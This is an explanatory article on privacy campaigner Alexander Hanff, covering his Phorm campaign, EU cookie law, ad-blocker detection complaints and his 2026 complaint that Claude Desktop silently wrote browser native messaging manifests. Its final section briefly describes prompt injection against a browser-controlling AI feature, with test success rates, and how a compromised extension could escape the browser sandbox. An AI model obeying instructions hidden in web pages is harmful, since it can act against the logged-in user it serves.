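# Alexander Hanff: privacy campaigns, legal complaints and writing on generative AI

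## Hanff's career and the privacy law behind it

Alexander Hanff is a computer scientist and privacy consultant who became known in Britain in 2008 for a campaign against Phorm, an advertising company whose system read broadband customers' web traffic. He has since worked for the campaign group Privacy International, run consultancies in Poland and Sweden, and taken complaints to regulators and police. He drew wider attention in 2023 with an article about ChatGPT's false report of his death. He writes on his blog, That Privacy Guy, that he filed a complaint in Malta in April 2026 against the AI company Anthropic over software that its desktop program installs.

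Most of these efforts concern the EU's ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC on privacy in electronic communications). Among other things, it restricts what a company may store or read on a person's phone or computer. Hanff told The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that he had lobbied for stronger enforcement of the directive for as long as he had worked in privacy.

### Career

Hanff began working in technology around 1990 and took a first degree in computer science and psychology. He spent about fifteen years in the industry, in jobs ranging from technical management to training and teaching. In 2005 he went back to university to study, as a sociologist, how technology affects society. He said on the podcast that he did so because he was increasingly worried that companies were using technology "to commoditize and control people". He wrote about surveillance and the US Patriot Act, and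 planned a dissertation on proprietary software in schools. A month before the deadline he came across a forum post about Phorm, dropped that topic and wrote a legal analysis of Phorm's use of deep packet inspection, which reads the content of internet traffic as it passes through a provider's network.

Hanff moved into privacy advocacy full time in 2008, according to *Alexander Hanff*, a speaker profile from the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA. He managed Privacy International's work on online privacy in London from April 2009 to January 2012. The job involved complaints to regulators, many conference speeches, and consultations with the European Commission, the UK Home Office and the US Federal Trade Commission on subjects such as behavioural advertising and surveillance.

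Hanff then moved into consultancy. He ran Think Privacy, based in Poland, and later launched Hanff & Co AB in Sweden, which advises organisations on complying with privacy law. *Alexander Hanff*, his entry in the online staff directory The Org, also lists him as a privacy principal at the medical technology company Hologic and as data protection officer at Nurix Therapeutics. On his blog he advertises WebSentinel, a service that records what a website does when it loads, for use as evidence in legal disputes. Hanff therefore sells advice and evidence in the field where he files complaints, and stricter enforcement would be good for his business. This is a reason to check his technical findings against other evidence, though it doesn't make his complaints wrong.

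He also holds a master of laws, though two sources, neither of them a university record, describe it slightly differently. In *About Alexander Hanff*, he gives the subject as privacy, data protection, cyber security and data management. The Org lists "Leadership" instead of data management and names Maastricht University as the place of study.

### The Google Wi-Fi complaint

One of the cases Hanff lists from his Privacy International years concerns Google. In 2010 the company admitted that its Street View cars, which photograph streets for online maps, had also recorded data from people's Wi-Fi networks. The cars were logging the locations of wireless hotspots, but they also stored some of the content ("payload data") sent over unencrypted networks, which any receiver in range can read. Silicon UK reported that the data came to about 600 gigabytes. Google called it a mistake and blamed an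 engineer for acting against company policy.

Privacy International did not believe this. After an audit of the software, the group argued that the code showed "intent to systematically intercept and record the content of communications", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Privacy group accuses Google of breaking law*. Intent mattered because it could turn a data protection failure into a crime. In June 2010 the group complained to the Metropolitan Police under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA), which makes illegal interception an offence, and the Wireless Telegraphy Act. According to EPIC's *Scotland Yard Commences Probe of Google Street View* (2010), the police expected to spend eight to ten days establishing the basic facts and to pass the case to a national specialist team if they found that Google had broken the law.

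They closed it that autumn after deciding that a criminal case under RIPA would not be appropriate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, had first concluded that the data it inspected could not be linked to identifiable people, but work with foreign regulators then turned up web addresses, passwords and email details. In November 2010 the ICO found a "significant breach" of the Data Protection Act, as Panopticon's *Google escapes fine over Street View cars, but must sign undertaking* (2010) records. The ICO demanded a written undertaking and an audit but imposed no fine.

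In 2012 the US Federal Communications Commission reported that the engineer had written the code with a manager's approval, and the ICO reopened its investigation, according to EDRi's *Google's Street View privacy breach again in the public eye* (2012). In June 2013 the ICO ordered Google to delete the remaining data within 35 days or face contempt of court. It blamed "a serious lack of management oversight" but found too little evidence that Google as a company had meant to collect personal data, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK's ICO Demands Google Delete Street View Data* (2013). Google told The Register (2013) that the project's leaders had never wanted the data and had not looked at it.

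Privacy International was therefore right that Google had broken the law, but it failed to persuade either the police or the ICO of the more serious charge. It is hard to say how much of this was Hanff's own work. He told the podcast that he handled the matter as part of his portfolio, which fits his job at the time. But Simon Davies, a director of the group, explained the complaint to Silicon UK, and the article does not mention Hanff.

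### Influence, expertise and credentials

Hanff's profiles make larger claims than this. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* says his work "led to sweeping changes to the ePrivacy Directive in 2009" and places him at "every stage" of the making of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. IAPP's *Alexander Hanff, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP* uses the milder phrase "directly involved". On his own site, Hanff writes that he "literally helped create these laws".

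There is little independent evidence that Hanff influenced privacy law. The closest is a news report, New Law Journal's *Commission takes on UK privacy laws in Phorm action* (April 2009), which confirms that the European Commission opened a case against the UK after internet users complained about Phorm. Hanff led a campaign of such complaints, so the report fits his account of how the Commission came to act. It doesn't show that the campaign changed the directive, because the Commission's case concerned Britain's failure to carry out the existing law, while the 2009 amendment rewrote the law for every member state. Hanff said on the podcast that the case "led on to" the amendment, which may be true, but no independent record available confirms it. Nor does any confirm his part in the GDPR, and a profile written for a conference is poor evidence that his lobbying influenced officials.

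Hanff also says that he worked with the European Parliament's drafting team on the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission proposed in 2017 to replace the directive. The proposal stalled among the member states, and the EU put it on hold in 2025, as the law firm Schjødt notes in *Privacy corner*.

The Org describes Hanff as an "Expert at the European Data Protection Board". The Board is an independent EU body made up of the heads of the national data protection authorities, and its role is to make sure they apply the rules consistently. It has no apparent staff post of this kind, so the title most likely refers to its Support Pool of Experts, which it set up to increase the authorities' capacity to supervise and enforce. Lawyers and technical specialists submit expressions of interest, and the Board draws up a reserve list. Authorities can then bring in people with the right skills at different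 stages of an investigation. EFDPO's *Support the EDPB's work as an expert* (2025) lists behavioural advertising, mobile apps, cryptology and artificial intelligence among the fields of expertise sought in the most recent call, in November 2025.

Members of the pool are not employees of the Board. The EDPB's *Specific Privacy Statement* (2025) refers to "external experts", and a notice about a pool report on smart glasses, which Europrivacy reposted, attributes the work to an outside contractor whose views are not necessarily the Board's. Hanff's background would suit the scheme well, but the only evidence that he belongs to it is an online profile, and the Board has not publicly confirmed his membership. Even a place on a reserve list would not show that any authority had given him work.

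His professional certifications are better documented. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) lists him as a certified specialist in European privacy law (CIPP/E) and in privacy technology (CIPT), and as a Fellow of Information Privacy (FIP). In 2026 he complained to the IAPP's office for Europe, the Middle East and Africa about the status of these certifications. By his account on That Privacy Guy, he paid his membership renewal on the day it fell due, within ten minutes of receiving the reminder, but the IAPP still showed his certifications as suspended for the whole day. The IAPP had promised in the reminder that benefits would "remain active for a short grace period". Hanff argued that even a short suspension can make a consultant lose a contract.

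Hanff's certifications were valid until August 2027, which makes the suspension look odd. The IAPP's *Certification Continuing Professional Education Policy* (2025) may partly explain it. A holder can lose certified status for not paying a maintenance fee. Hanff describes membership as the alternative to paying that fee, but membership can run on different dates from the certificate. The system could therefore record a lapse in membership as an unpaid fee. That would explain the suspension but not the broken promise of a grace period. The IAPP does not appear to have answered in public.

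### What Article 5(3) requires

Hanff's complaints centre on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Under this rule, anyone storing information on a user's device ("terminal equipment" in the directive), or reading information already there, needs the user's prior consent, unless the step is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The original 2002 text gave users a right to refuse. The 2009 amendment replaced this with the consent requirement, which is why it matters who gets credit for the amendment.

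When someone opens a news site that uses an advertising cookie, code from an advertising network makes the browser save a small file containing a random number. If the same person later opens another site that carries the network's adverts, the browser sends the number back. The network can then link both visits to one browser and add the second to a profile. Article 5(3) applies both to saving the number and to reading it, and the site must get consent before the browser saves it. A cookie that stores the contents of a shopper's basket doesn't need consent, because the shop can't provide the service without it.

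In *Planet49* (case C-673/17), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 on a German company that ran online prize draws and asked for consent to cookies with a box already ticked. The court held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. It also held that Article 5(3) protects any information on the device, whether or not it is personal data, so it covers even a random number that identifies nobody. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff cites the ruling against the consent banners themselves, writing that every banner system he has looked at in fifteen years sets a cookie before the user has agreed to anything.

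The GDPR applies only to personal data, but it covers almost anything a company does with that data, on or off the device. It also offers several legal grounds for processing. A company may be able to rely on a contract with the user or on its own "legitimate interests", whereas Article 5(3) allows only consent or strict necessity. Both laws apply when a cookie collects personal data. The site then needs consent, as the GDPR defines it, to place the cookie, and a legal ground for whatever it does with the data afterwards. Hanff argues that without valid consent for the cookie, any later use of the data is also unlawful, because the GDPR requires lawful processing and a company cannot lawfully use data it took unlawfully.

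He reads the necessity exception narrowly too. Many websites load their fonts from Google's servers, and each request sends Google information about the visitor. A site could keep the same fonts on its own server, so in Hanff's view the connection to Google is never strictly necessary and needs consent. He says the same of visitor statistics, though the law on those may change. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, EU member states agreed in 2026 on a negotiating position that would leave the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive but exempt more purposes from consent, including audience measurement and device security. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

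### Where a complaint can go

Someone who finds an unlawful cookie, or a program installed without their consent, can complain to the police, a regulator or the European Commission.

The police need a criminal offence to investigate, and the directive does not create one by itself, so a complainant has to find one in national law, such as illegal interception or unauthorised access to a computer. In the Google case, the ICO could rule on data protection, but breaches of RIPA "are a matter for the police", its spokesman said in IBTimes UK's *Google Street View Wi-Fi Snooping Could Lead To UK Police Investigation*. The case also shows that the main difficulty is proving intent.

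Complaints more usually go to a data protection authority, which need not prove a crime. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border complaints. This process can be slow and contentious. When the Austrian group NOYB complained in Vienna about cookies on the site of VRT, a Flemish broadcaster, the Austrian authority passed the case to Belgium. The Belgian authority dismissed it and the European Data Protection Board overturned the dismissal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on EDPB ruling* (2026). A new EU regulation should speed up such cases, but Gibson Dunn (2026) says it will apply only from spring 2027.

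The one-stop-shop does not cover the ePrivacy Directive. Each member state writes the directive into its own law and chooses who enforces it. Hanff told the podcast that in many states the enforcer is the telecoms regulator, which he considers too friendly to business. Complaints about the same cookie can therefore go to different bodies, depending on which law the complainant invokes. A complaint can also be left without a regulator to handle it if a state's rules don't cover companies based elsewhere. Hanff says the Maltese authority told him in 2026 that this was true of Malta's rules.

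The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state, though not against a company, for failing to carry out EU law. It first puts its objections to the government in writing, and can take the state to the Court of Justice if it is not satisfied with the answer. A complainant cannot make the Commission open a case and gets no compensation if the Commission wins. But a successful case can force a country to change its law, and in 2008 Hanff asked the Commission to bring one against the United Kingdom.

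## The campaign against Phorm, 2008 to 2012

Phorm wanted to sell advertising based on what people read across the whole web, and it needed internet providers' help to do so. In early 2008 BT, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, which together had roughly 10 million broadband subscribers, were all considering its system, Webwise. The equipment sat inside the provider's network, so Webwise could read almost any unencrypted page a customer opened. An ordinary advertising network can detect a visit only if the site carries its adverts.

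### How Webwise worked

In March 2008 Phorm explained the system to Richard Clayton, a computer security researcher at Cambridge and treasurer of the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a think tank on technology law. *The Phorm “Webwise” System* (Clayton, 2008) describes the system step by step. Clayton sent Phorm a draft to correct before publishing it.

The system first had to recognise the customer. When someone opened CNN's front page for the first time, equipment in the provider's network detected that the request carried no Phorm cookie and diverted it to a machine that posed as CNN. That machine sent the browser to webwise.net, where the system looked for an existing identifier or assigned a new one, a random 16-byte number, and saved it in a cookie. The system then sent the browser back to the imitation CNN, which saved a second cookie containing the same number under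 CNN's name. The request reached the real CNN only after these steps, and the provider's equipment removed the extra cookie on the way. The customer saw the page load as usual.

The provider's equipment also copied the traffic in both directions. A machine called the Profiler removed numbers, email addresses and very common words from each page and kept the ten most frequent words that remained. It added any terms the customer had typed into a major search engine. The words, the page's address and the customer's number then went to a server that Phorm controlled, which compared them with advertisers' categories, or "channels". A page with many mentions of "flight" and "hotel" counted as travel. The server then discarded the words and the address and stored only the category, the customer's number and the date, for six months at most.

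Phorm used these records when the same customer visited a site that had joined its advertising network. The browser requested an advert from webwise.net and included the number. An airline might have asked to reach people who had visited three or more travel sites in the past week. If the customer qualified, the airline entered an instant auction against other advertisers, and Phorm's server returned the winner's advert.

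Customers could refuse tracking. The system recorded the refusal in a cookie too, so anyone who cleared their cookies, as security guides often advised, deleted their refusal. Phorm told Clayton that it preferred to include customers unless they opted out, because more people would then use the system.

### BT's secret trials

BT had already tested an earlier version, PageSense, on its customers in 2006 and 2007 without telling them. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides on criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, later put the number of customers involved in 2006 at about 18,000, according to SCL's *BT and Phorm* (2011). BBC News' *BT escapes prosecution over web snooping* gives more than 16,000 for that year, while an earlier BBC report linked 30,000 subscribers to the tests of both years. Hanff wrote in May 2008 that the trials had included more than 100,000 people.

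The CPS figure is the most reliable because prosecutors had evidence from BT and the police and took expert advice on how many people were affected. It doesn't include a separate count for 2007, so the total could be higher, but nothing in the CPS statement supports a figure of 100,000.

An internal BT report on the 2006 trial leaked in 2008. In BBC News' *UK: Call to prosecute BT for ad trial*, Clayton, who had read the report, said that the trial was "against the law of the land" and that a prosecution must follow. Hanff told ISPreview, a broadband news site, that hiding the test from customers had obviously been one of BT's highest priorities. He also asked why BT had treated placing cookies as a legal problem in 2007 but not in 2008. BT ran a third trial late that year, this time in public.

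### Hanff's legal analysis and the replies

Hanff published his dissertation, *An analysis of the BT covert trials of Phorm technologies in 2006/2007*, on 1 May 2008. He applied four main laws to the trials: the interception law RIPA, the Fraud Act, the Data Protection Act and the British regulations that implemented the ePrivacy Directive. He concluded that BT had not obtained the informed consent these laws required, which made the trials "illegal under criminal law and unlawful under common law", and he asked the authorities to investigate. He acknowledged that he had no background in law and thanked Nicholas Bohm, FIPR's general counsel, for commenting on a draft.

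Bohm had explained the criminal case in his own analysis, published eight days earlier. Under RIPA, intentionally intercepting a communication without lawful authority is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Interception means making the content available to someone other than the sender or recipient. It is lawful if both consent, or if the interceptor has reasonable grounds to believe they do.

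In a January 2008 note, the Home Office suggested that content might not be "made available to a person" if a filter analysed and then deleted it. Bohm (2008) disputed this in *The Phorm “Webwise” System*, using RIPA's rules on state interception. The act lets the state intercept communications in bulk and then restricts which ones officials may read, so it treats them as intercepted before anyone has looked at them. He saw no reason to treat a private company's filter differently.

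Bohm also argued that even a customer who consented to Webwise could not consent on behalf of the websites and the people who wrote to them. Phorm's system skipped just over 25 webmail sites, but a single popular webmail package ran on at least 6,000 sites. Bohm considered the cookie in CNN's name a fraud because it misrepresented who had placed it.

Not all lawyers agreed. *The law of Phorm*, a commentary from the law firm Pinsent Masons, found no problem under RIPA as long as the customer had consented, and discussed whether a website's permission could be implied. Without the customer's consent, though, it called Phorm illegal and "a clear and serious breach of RIPA". Bohm was mainly concerned with the service the providers planned to launch, and assumed for the sake of argument that customers would agree to it. Hanff was writing about trials that BT had hidden from its customers, so the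 commentary supports his case without the harder argument about websites' permission.

Phorm replied to Hanff in June 2008, after he gave an interview to ISPreview. In *Alexander Hanff (Anti-Phorm) Interview* (Jackson, 2008), he said that Phorm wanted to turn people into products and sell information about them "to the highest bidders". He also predicted "mission creep", citing patent applications and Phorm's entry in the Information Commissioner's register, which he said showed plans to handle financial data and send it outside the EU.

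Alex Laity, Phorm's communications director, called these remarks "inaccurate and misleading" in a reply that Jackson printed. Laity said Phorm could not sell personal data because its system stored neither browsing histories nor anything that identified a person, and that customers would always have a choice once the service launched. Laity also said the register entry covered ordinary business records, such as staff reviews, and had nothing to do with the advertising system.

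Phorm had the stronger argument about the sale of data. According to Clayton, advertisers bid to show an advert and never received anyone's browsing history. Phorm's claim to anonymity was weaker. The provider's equipment sometimes failed to remove the cookie it had placed in a website's name, and Bohm pointed out that the site could then read the cookie's number and link it to a customer it knew by name. Laity's reply also left out the main charge, that BT had intercepted people's communications without asking them, and a promise of future choice did not answer it.

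Laity defended Phorm by quoting Clayton, who had written that the company had "some justification" for saying it could not identify individuals. Clayton accepted much of this claim, but he did not think it made the system lawful. In *Phorm*, a set of slides from May 2008, Clayton (2008) wrote that "your privacy is violated even if you are anonymous" and compared Webwise to a post office that opens all letters so it can deliver better junk mail.

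BT maintained that the trials were legal. The ICO said in spring 2008 that it was reviewing information from Phorm and would monitor the system as its launch approached. According to a letter from FIPR to the Home Secretary, the ICO would not examine the interception question, on the grounds that the Home Office had dealt with it. But the Home Office had not settled the question. It described its note, *Targeted online advertising*, as informal guidance and repeated that only the courts could give a definitive interpretation of the law. The ICO found no evidence that the trials had caused "significant detriment to the individuals involved" and took no action.

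### The police and the prosecutors

Hanff and other campaigners protested outside BT's annual general meeting at the Barbican in London on 16 July 2008. He had told Jackson that he wanted publicity and a criminal investigation. After the meeting, campaigners gave the City of London Police a dossier of evidence. The police questioned BT, and TechRadar's *Police question BT about secret Phorm trials* reported this as the start of a full investigation.

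On 22 September Detective Sergeant Barry Murray told Hanff by email that the police would not investigate because BT and Phorm had committed no offence. MarkJ (2008) printed the email in *Police Drop Phorm Investigation Due to Complexity, Cost and Implied Consent*. Murray wrote that the companies had lacked criminal intent and that customers had given "a level of implied consent", since the tests aimed to improve BT's products. He considered the matter a civil dispute on which the police should not spend public money.

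These reasons were poor. People cannot imply consent to something a company has kept secret from them, as Bohm said at the time. He added that the relevant intent was the intent to intercept, which was the whole purpose of the equipment. Murray also suggested that Hanff complain through the Office of Surveillance Commissioners. Hanff replied that this office dealt only with public bodies, not companies.

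In October 2008 Hanff asked the CPS for consent to prosecute, which RIPA requires. In 2010 the CPS was still collecting technical evidence and waiting for advice from a senior barrister, according to IAPP's *Criminal case against BT being considered* (2010). The CPS refused consent on 8 April 2011.

The CPS said the available evidence gave no realistic prospect of conviction, and that more evidence would make no difference because a prosecution would not be in the public interest. It reasoned that BT and Phorm had taken legal advice and could have made an honest mistake about the law, had cooperated with the police, and were unlikely to do it again. It also said that the trial of Phorm's system had been short, the data had been anonymised and destroyed, nobody had shown any loss, and a court would probably impose only a nominal penalty. It did not repeat the police's claim that there had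 been no offence.

Hanff said that the CPS had acknowledged an offence, but its published statement refers only to "alleged" criminality and "possibly unlawful" interception. His other objections were stronger. Murray had also worked on the CPS investigation despite Hanff's objections, and Hanff later asked the police for records of the detective's contacts with Phorm. He also warned that a company could now avoid prosecution just by getting a legal opinion in its favour. MarkJ (2011) replied in *CPS Will Not Prosecute Phorm or BT* that such opinions do carry some weight.

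The timing makes the legal advice less impressive. The Register's *Phorm papers reveal BT's backwards approach to wiretap law* (2008) reported that BT approached government experts only after enrolling 18,000 customers. The Home Office wrote its note in January 2008, after both secret trials. BT may well have had private advice before it began, but it cannot have relied on the government's view in 2006.

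Hanff considered asking a court to review the refusal, but said he had no money for it. He was working for Privacy International by then, though he told ISPreview that the Phorm case was "my own private work".

### "Stop Phoul Play" and BT's withdrawal

The campaign hurt Phorm's business more than its legal position. Hanff told Jackson in June 2008 that Phorm's share price had fallen from about £36 to £10 in four months, which he blamed entirely on bad publicity. He hoped Phorm would run out of money and customers even if the authorities refused to act.

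In April 2009, Phorm launched a website called "Stop Phoul Play" in response to what it described as a smear campaign by "privacy pirates". Phorm said on the site that bloggers who disagreed with the campaigners were swarmed by "letter-writers" and bullied by oddballs. The blog post *Phorm come out clubbing from the ropes* (2009) described the tone as bizarre and unprofessional, although its author was more sympathetic to advertisers than most.

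BT dropped Phorm in July 2009. No British court or regulator had ordered Phorm to stop, but according to MarkJ (2012), in *Europe Drops Phorm Related UK Internet Privacy Infringement Case*, it had to abandon its British plans because bad publicity had made the service "too hot" for providers.

### The Commission's case against the United Kingdom

Hanff and other internet users had also complained to the European Commission. MarkJ (2009) reported in *EU Warns UK Government over Phorm Inaction* that Viviane Reding, the telecoms commissioner, had sent the UK government three letters about Phorm by February 2009 and had not received a satisfactory answer. The Commission opened infringement proceedings on 14 April 2009. In October it sent a reasoned opinion, the second formal stage, and gave the government two months to reply. On 30 September 2010 it decided to refer the case to the EU's Court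 of Justice.

By then the Commission had identified three defects in British law, according to Agence Europe's *UK referred to Court of Justice* (2010). The first was that no independent authority supervised some kinds of interception. Hanff had run into this gap when Murray referred him to an office with no power over companies. The second was that RIPA required an interceptor to have only "reasonable grounds for believing" that people had consented, while EU law required their actual consent. The third was that RIPA punished interception only if it was intentional. The police had relied on implied consent and a lack of criminal intent when they refused to investigate, so the Commission was objecting to much the same weaknesses that had worked in BT's favour.

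The government amended RIPA in 2011 to remove the "reasonable grounds" defence and to let the Interception of Communications Commissioner, an independent official, fine companies up to £50,000 for unintentional unlawful interception. The European Commission closed its case on 26 January 2012 (Shrimpling, 2012, *EC drops action v UK over RIPA*), so the court never ruled on whether Britain had broken EU law. The amendment came too late to affect BT's trials.

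### How much of this was Hanff's doing

In 2026 Hanff cited the case as a precedent for action against Malta, writing on That Privacy Guy that the Commission had opened it "upon my request". He had asked it to, as had others. *Telecoms*, the Commission's press release on the opening of the case, mentions "a series of complaints by UK internet users" and the Commission's long correspondence with the British authorities. The announcement of the court referral also credits users' complaints, and Hanff says in his article that "civil society" lodged complaints. His request was probably one of several causes, and may have been an important one, but the official record does not single it out.

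Other people did most of the technical and legal groundwork. FIPR told the Information Commissioner in March 2008 that Webwise involved illegal interception, well before Hanff's dissertation appeared. Clayton established how the system worked, and Bohm made the fullest legal argument. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, sent its director to the meeting with Phorm and publicised Bohm's analysis.

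Peter John, from Bath, went to the police before Hanff did, taking a file of evidence to Avon and Somerset Police in April 2008. An inspector told him that RIPA was a matter for the Home Office, but the Home Office said it had no investigative role.

Hanff's contribution was persistence. He applied the argument to the trials, where it was strongest, organised the protest, and pursued the criminal complaint for another two and a half years after the police refused to investigate. Even the unsuccessful complaints were useful, because the police and the CPS gave written reasons that anyone could compare with EU law.

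Some details he gave in 2026 do not match the official record. He dated the secret trials to 2007 and 2008, but they took place in 2006 and 2007, and the trial of late 2008 was public. He put the number of customers in the tens of thousands, which is possible for both trials together. A figure in the millions would fit only the providers' combined customer base, which Webwise never reached. It was also the police who turned the case down in 2008, and prosecutors did not do so until April 2011.

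## Complaints about tracking and AI software on users' devices

BT ran the Phorm trials on its own network, but Hanff's later complaints mostly concern what companies put on a person's phone or computer. He argues in them that, under Article 5(3), a company needs the owner's consent before it stores or runs anything on the device. He has used this argument against cookies, scripts that detect ad blockers and, since 2026, AI software.

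### Cookie banners and ad-blocker detection

Hanff objects to cookie banners because, he says, they set a cookie before the visitor has answered. A cookie that stores the visitor's answer may well count as strictly necessary, but there is nothing to store until the visitor answers. Hanff made this argument on That Privacy Guy while explaining what a lawful banner would look like, not in a complaint against a particular company. He also says there that he has filed two complaints about the shopping platform Shopify. He says its code fabricates users' consent. He has not announced a result for either complaint.

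Many publishers use scripts to check whether a visitor is blocking adverts. These scripts can look for changes to the page or for advert components that failed to load. As part of his campaign over ad blockers, Hanff asked the European Commission whether Article 5(3) covers such scripts, and in May 2016 the Commission replied that it does. In a letter quoted in Nieman Lab's *Saying publishers’ anti-adblock tactics are illegal* (2016), the Commission wrote that the rule is not limited to "any particular type of information or technology". The rule would therefore apply when a website stores a detection script on a user's device.

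The same month, Hanff sent a cease-and-desist letter to the publisher IDG UK, which defied it. He planned to send more to publishers in almost a dozen countries and to go to regulators or the courts if they refused. When Nieman Lab asked how publishers could detect ad blockers legally, he said there were ways but "they can pay me for it".

Critics said Hanff had misread the law. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said in remarks republished by the IAPP that Hanff was "stretching the law", because a detector looks for a function of the device, not information stored on it. James Roven, who developed an anti-ad-blocking tool, argued that guessing from a browser's behaviour is not the same as reading its files. Both objections concern reading information, but the Commission had relied on the storage of the script, which has to reach the device before it can run. Frederik Borgesius,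 a researcher in information law at the University of Amsterdam, agreed that this seemed to require consent.

The Commission's reading is problematic because it covers almost every script on the web, so whether a script needs consent depends almost entirely on whether it is strictly necessary. A publisher can argue that it needs to detect ad blockers to keep its site free, but the exception covers only services the visitor requested, and few visitors request ad-blocker detection.

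In response to the letter, IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body, called Hanff's view "a very extreme interpretation" but advised cautious publishers to ask for consent in a banner or on a page shown before the site. The letter did not bind regulators or courts. Roth (2023) reports in *YouTube’s ad blocking crackdown is facing a new challenge* that the Commission itself proposed in 2017 to let websites check for ad blockers without permission. That proposal never became law, and Roth saw little sign that the 2016 letter had changed what websites do.

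Hanff tried again after YouTube began refusing to play videos for people with ad blockers. In October 2023 he complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), citing the 2016 letter and asking it to make YouTube stop using its detection tools. He told Roth that such scripts were "spyware". Google denied this, and YouTube said it would cooperate with any questions from the DPC. Hanff said that by November the DPC had acknowledged the complaint and exchanged emails with him.

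The DPC does not appear to have published a decision. In 2026 Hanff wrote on That Privacy Guy that the DPC had rejected one of his ePrivacy complaints several years earlier because he did not live in Ireland. He didn't say which complaint, so the DPC may have rejected the YouTube complaint for that reason or may never have decided it.

### What Claude Desktop installed

In April 2026, Hanff found an unfamiliar file in the Brave browser's folder on his Mac while debugging one of his own programs. It came from Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for its AI model Claude. He described the discovery in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

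The file was a native messaging manifest. Browser extensions normally run in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. When an extension wants to start an ordinary program, the browser looks for a manifest that names the program and the extensions allowed to start it. This manifest named a helper program inside Claude Desktop and three extensions, none of which Hanff had installed. If one of them were added to Brave, it could start the helper, which would run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

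Hanff then audited a second Mac. He found seven identical copies of the manifest, with matching digital fingerprints (MD5 hashes), in the folders of Chrome, Brave, Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. Of these browsers, only Chrome and Brave were installed. Hanff wrote that four were missing, but his own listing shows five.

The app's logs recorded 31 completed installations. The Chrome copy was created in December 2025 and the other six in January 2026, but all seven were last modified within about a second of each other on the night of 16 April. Hanff concluded that Claude Desktop rewrites the files every time it starts, so deleting them is useless. The logs show that the app installed the files repeatedly, but proving that it did so at every launch would also require a record of launches, which Hanff did not publish.

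The evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the files is very strong. Its logs list each browser and folder, and macOS had put the same origin tag on the logs and on the two manifests Hanff checked. Other people found the files too. Pape (2026), in *Anthropic's risking its positive PR*, reports that other data protection experts confirmed the findings but doubted that Anthropic had broken the law.

Hanff has less evidence for his accusation that Anthropic put the file in browsers it publicly does not support, such as Brave and Arc. The page he quotes is about Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers, which has its own manifest, and he warns readers not to confuse the two products. The same page is his source for what the bridge can do, including reading web pages, filling in forms and using sites where the user is already logged in.

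The security company Trail of Bits links the Claude Desktop file to Cowork, a feature that lets the app control a browser, so the bridge probably has similar powers. But we can't determine from the Claude Code page which browsers Anthropic meant Claude Desktop to support.

### Whether it was spyware

Hanff called the file "spyware" and a "back door", but he acknowledged that "at rest, the bridge does nothing", because the helper runs only when one of the three extensions calls it. His fuller description, a dormant "spyware capability", is more accurate than his headline. He found no evidence that Anthropic had used the bridge to collect anything from his computer.

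The security company Malwarebytes rejected the label "spyware" in *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026), but accepted that the file gave attackers more ways to try to get into a computer. It noted that native messaging is a standard browser feature and that the bridge works only with a matching extension. It still criticised Anthropic for installing the file silently, and for browsers that users did not have. Antiy CERT, from a Chinese security company, was harsher in *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre Configuration of High Privilege Browser Communication Channels*, calling the behaviour "highly dangerous".

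The manifest makes it easier for an attacker who takes over one of the three extensions to escape the sandbox, because the extension can start the helper at once. Without the manifest, the attacker would have to find another way out. Hanff overstates his case when he says that writing a manifest otherwise requires a prompt or special privileges, since Claude Desktop wrote seven without either. But his main point holds because an extension can't write a manifest from inside the sandbox.

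He also overstated the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in a web page. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. Hanff gave both figures, but then wrote that an attacker could compromise the feature "roughly one time in four", which is the rate without defences. The rate with defences is about one in nine. Neither figure applies to someone who has only the manifest, because both come from tests of the extension.

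### The legal claim and Anthropic's silence

Hanff's case under Article 5(3) does not depend on calling the manifest spyware. The manifest is information stored on a user's device, and since *Planet49* it doesn't matter that it contains no personal data. The open question is whether the file was strictly necessary for something the user had asked for, and it is hard to see how it was for the five missing browsers. Anthropic would have a better argument if Hanff had chosen to let Claude control Chrome, but he had not.

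Anthropic's help page tells users to switch on a browser connector in the desktop app's settings and then download the extension, so Anthropic could have waited for users to make that choice before adding the manifest. Hanff proposed that Claude Desktop write the manifest only after the user installs the extension, and only for that browser. He also wanted Anthropic to tell existing users about the files and offer to remove them. Pape thought that negligence was the most likely explanation, and that perhaps the company's developers and privacy staff had not talked to each other or someone had left a feature from a test version in the public release.

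On 21 April Hanff sent Anthropic a cease-and-desist letter, which he published on That Privacy Guy. He gave the company 72 hours to issue an update that removed the manifests from Claude Desktop and Claude Code and restored them only after the user installed the extension. Otherwise, he said, he would file criminal and civil complaints. Besides Article 5(3), he cited Article 337C of Malta's Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to install or alter software without authorisation. He added that he used Anthropic's services every day and was not against the company.

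When he published the letter, Hanff said that Anthropic had not answered his earlier messages. Malwarebytes also asked the company for comment but had none to publish. Hanff says the app was still writing the files on 27 April. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the complaint or announced a change to the installation since then. Its help page covers the connector but does not make clear whether current versions still write the manifests in advance.

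### The complaint in Malta

Hanff complained to Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC) on 27 April. He counted 18 times since 9 March that Claude Desktop had written manifests to his device. His audit listed 31 installations, but the two figures may be consistent because the complaint covers only those seven weeks.

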